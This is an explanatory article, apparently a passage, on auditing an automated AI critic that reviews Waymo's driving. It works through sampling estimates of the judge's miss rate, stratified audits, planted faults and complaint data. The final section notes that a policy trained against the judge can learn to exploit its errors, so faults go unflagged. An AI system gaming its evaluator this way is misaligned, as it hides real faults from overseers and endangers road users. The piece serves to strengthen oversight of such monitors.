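Waymo uses an AI critic to look for undesirable driving on the road and in simulation, from unsafe or illegal behaviour to rough turns and uncomfortable braking. This frees its engineers to concentrate on the most complex cases. Waymo argues that without a discerning critic, there is a risk that the driving system would be used to evaluate its own performance.

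A separate critic helps only if it makes different mistakes from the driver. If neither recognises a pedestrian in dark clothing, the critic won't flag the driver's near miss with that pedestrian. Waymo's description of the Critic doesn't include its accuracy or miss rate, the source of its training labels, or how often people review driving that it passed.

People could check only a sample. If the Critic flagged 2% of Waymo's driving, then at the weekly mileage assumed earlier, watching all the flagged driving would take 40 full-time viewers for the road miles and 400,000 for the simulated ones.

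### Auditing a judge

Suppose an automated judge reviews a million 30-second clips and flags 2% of them. People then watch separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged clips.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Clips people watch | 500 | 2,000 |
| Faults they find | 400 (80%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Estimated faults in all clips | 16,000 | 980 |
| 95% range | 15,300 to 16,700 | 120 to 3,500 |

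The auditors know fairly precisely how many real faults the model judge flagged, but much less about how many it missed. Their best estimate is that it caught 94% of all faults. The true figure could be anywhere from 82% to 99%, even though people watched four times as many unflagged clips as flagged ones.

The precision depends mainly on how many misses people find, and two is very few. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, people would need to find about 96. At one miss per 1,000 clips, they would have to watch 96,000 clips, which would take 800 hours and cost $24,000 at $30 an hour. Estimating the number of flagged faults equally well would take only 24 clips and 12 minutes.

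A better judge is harder to audit. If only one in 10,000 unflagged clips contained a missed fault, the same precision would require checking 960,000 clips, or nearly all of them. Even if a check of 2,000 clips found no misses, there could still be almost 1,500 in the full set.

Auditors' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly call one good clip in 1,000 faulty, they will report about two misses in 2,000 clips even when the judge has missed nothing, so a second person should check every apparent miss. If auditors notice only 80% of the faults in the clips they watch, the estimate of 980 should be 1,225. Auditors may also relax if they know a clip has passed, so it helps to mix flagged and unflagged clips and hide the judge's verdicts.

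### Choosing better clips for the audit

Most model judges give a score as well as a verdict, and misses are likely to be more common among doubtful clips, those that only just passed. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged clips are doubtful and contain 700 of the 980 misses, while the other 960,000 contain 280. The table shows how far the estimated total of misses would typically be from the truth (one standard error) if people watched 2,000 clips.

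| Clips watched | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 690 misses |
| 1,000 doubtful and 1,000 others | 530 misses |
| 370 doubtful and 1,630 others | 450 misses |

The last split is as precise as a random sample of almost 4,800 clips. People should still spend most of their viewing time on clips the judge confidently passed. Misses are rarer there, but each one found represents hundreds more. If people watched only the doubtful clips, they would find many more faults to fix but learn nothing about the other 280 faults.

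The auditors have to estimate the misses in each group separately before adding the results. In the last split, each miss found among the doubtful clips represents about 54 misses, and each one found among the others represents about 590, so dividing the total found by 2,000 would give the wrong answer. Developers can use the same method to watch more clips with pedestrians and cyclists, where a missed fault could do the most harm.

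Planting faults is another way to get more out of an audit. A developer could simulate 1,000 dangerously close passes, have people confirm that they look dangerous (about eight hours of viewing), and run them through the judge. If the judge misses 60, its miss rate for such passes is 6%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. But this tests only faults that someone thought to plant, and the judge may miss simulated faults more or less often than real ones.

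Passengers' complaints can reveal faults that nobody planted. Suppose people confirm 200 faults from complaints, and the judge had flagged 150 of them. That 75% is well below the 94% estimated from the random audit. Complaints aren't a random sample of faults, but the gap suggests that the judge tends to miss a specific kind of fault, such as braking that feels much worse than it looks on camera.

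### Auditing again after training

An audit result can go out of date when the policy changes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the developer trains the policy to avoid whatever the judge flags, and the number of real faults among a million clips, flagged and unflagged, changes as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the judge flags | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Faults the judge misses | 980 | 980 |
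| Share of faults the judge catches | 94% | 62% |

Flagged faults fall by 90%, while all faults fall by 85%. The judge now misses more than a third of the remaining faults, because training penalised only the faults it flagged. If the policy also learns to exploit the judge's errors, missed faults will increase while flagged faults keep falling. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit of unflagged clips after each round of training, using new clips that neither the policy nor the judge has trained on.
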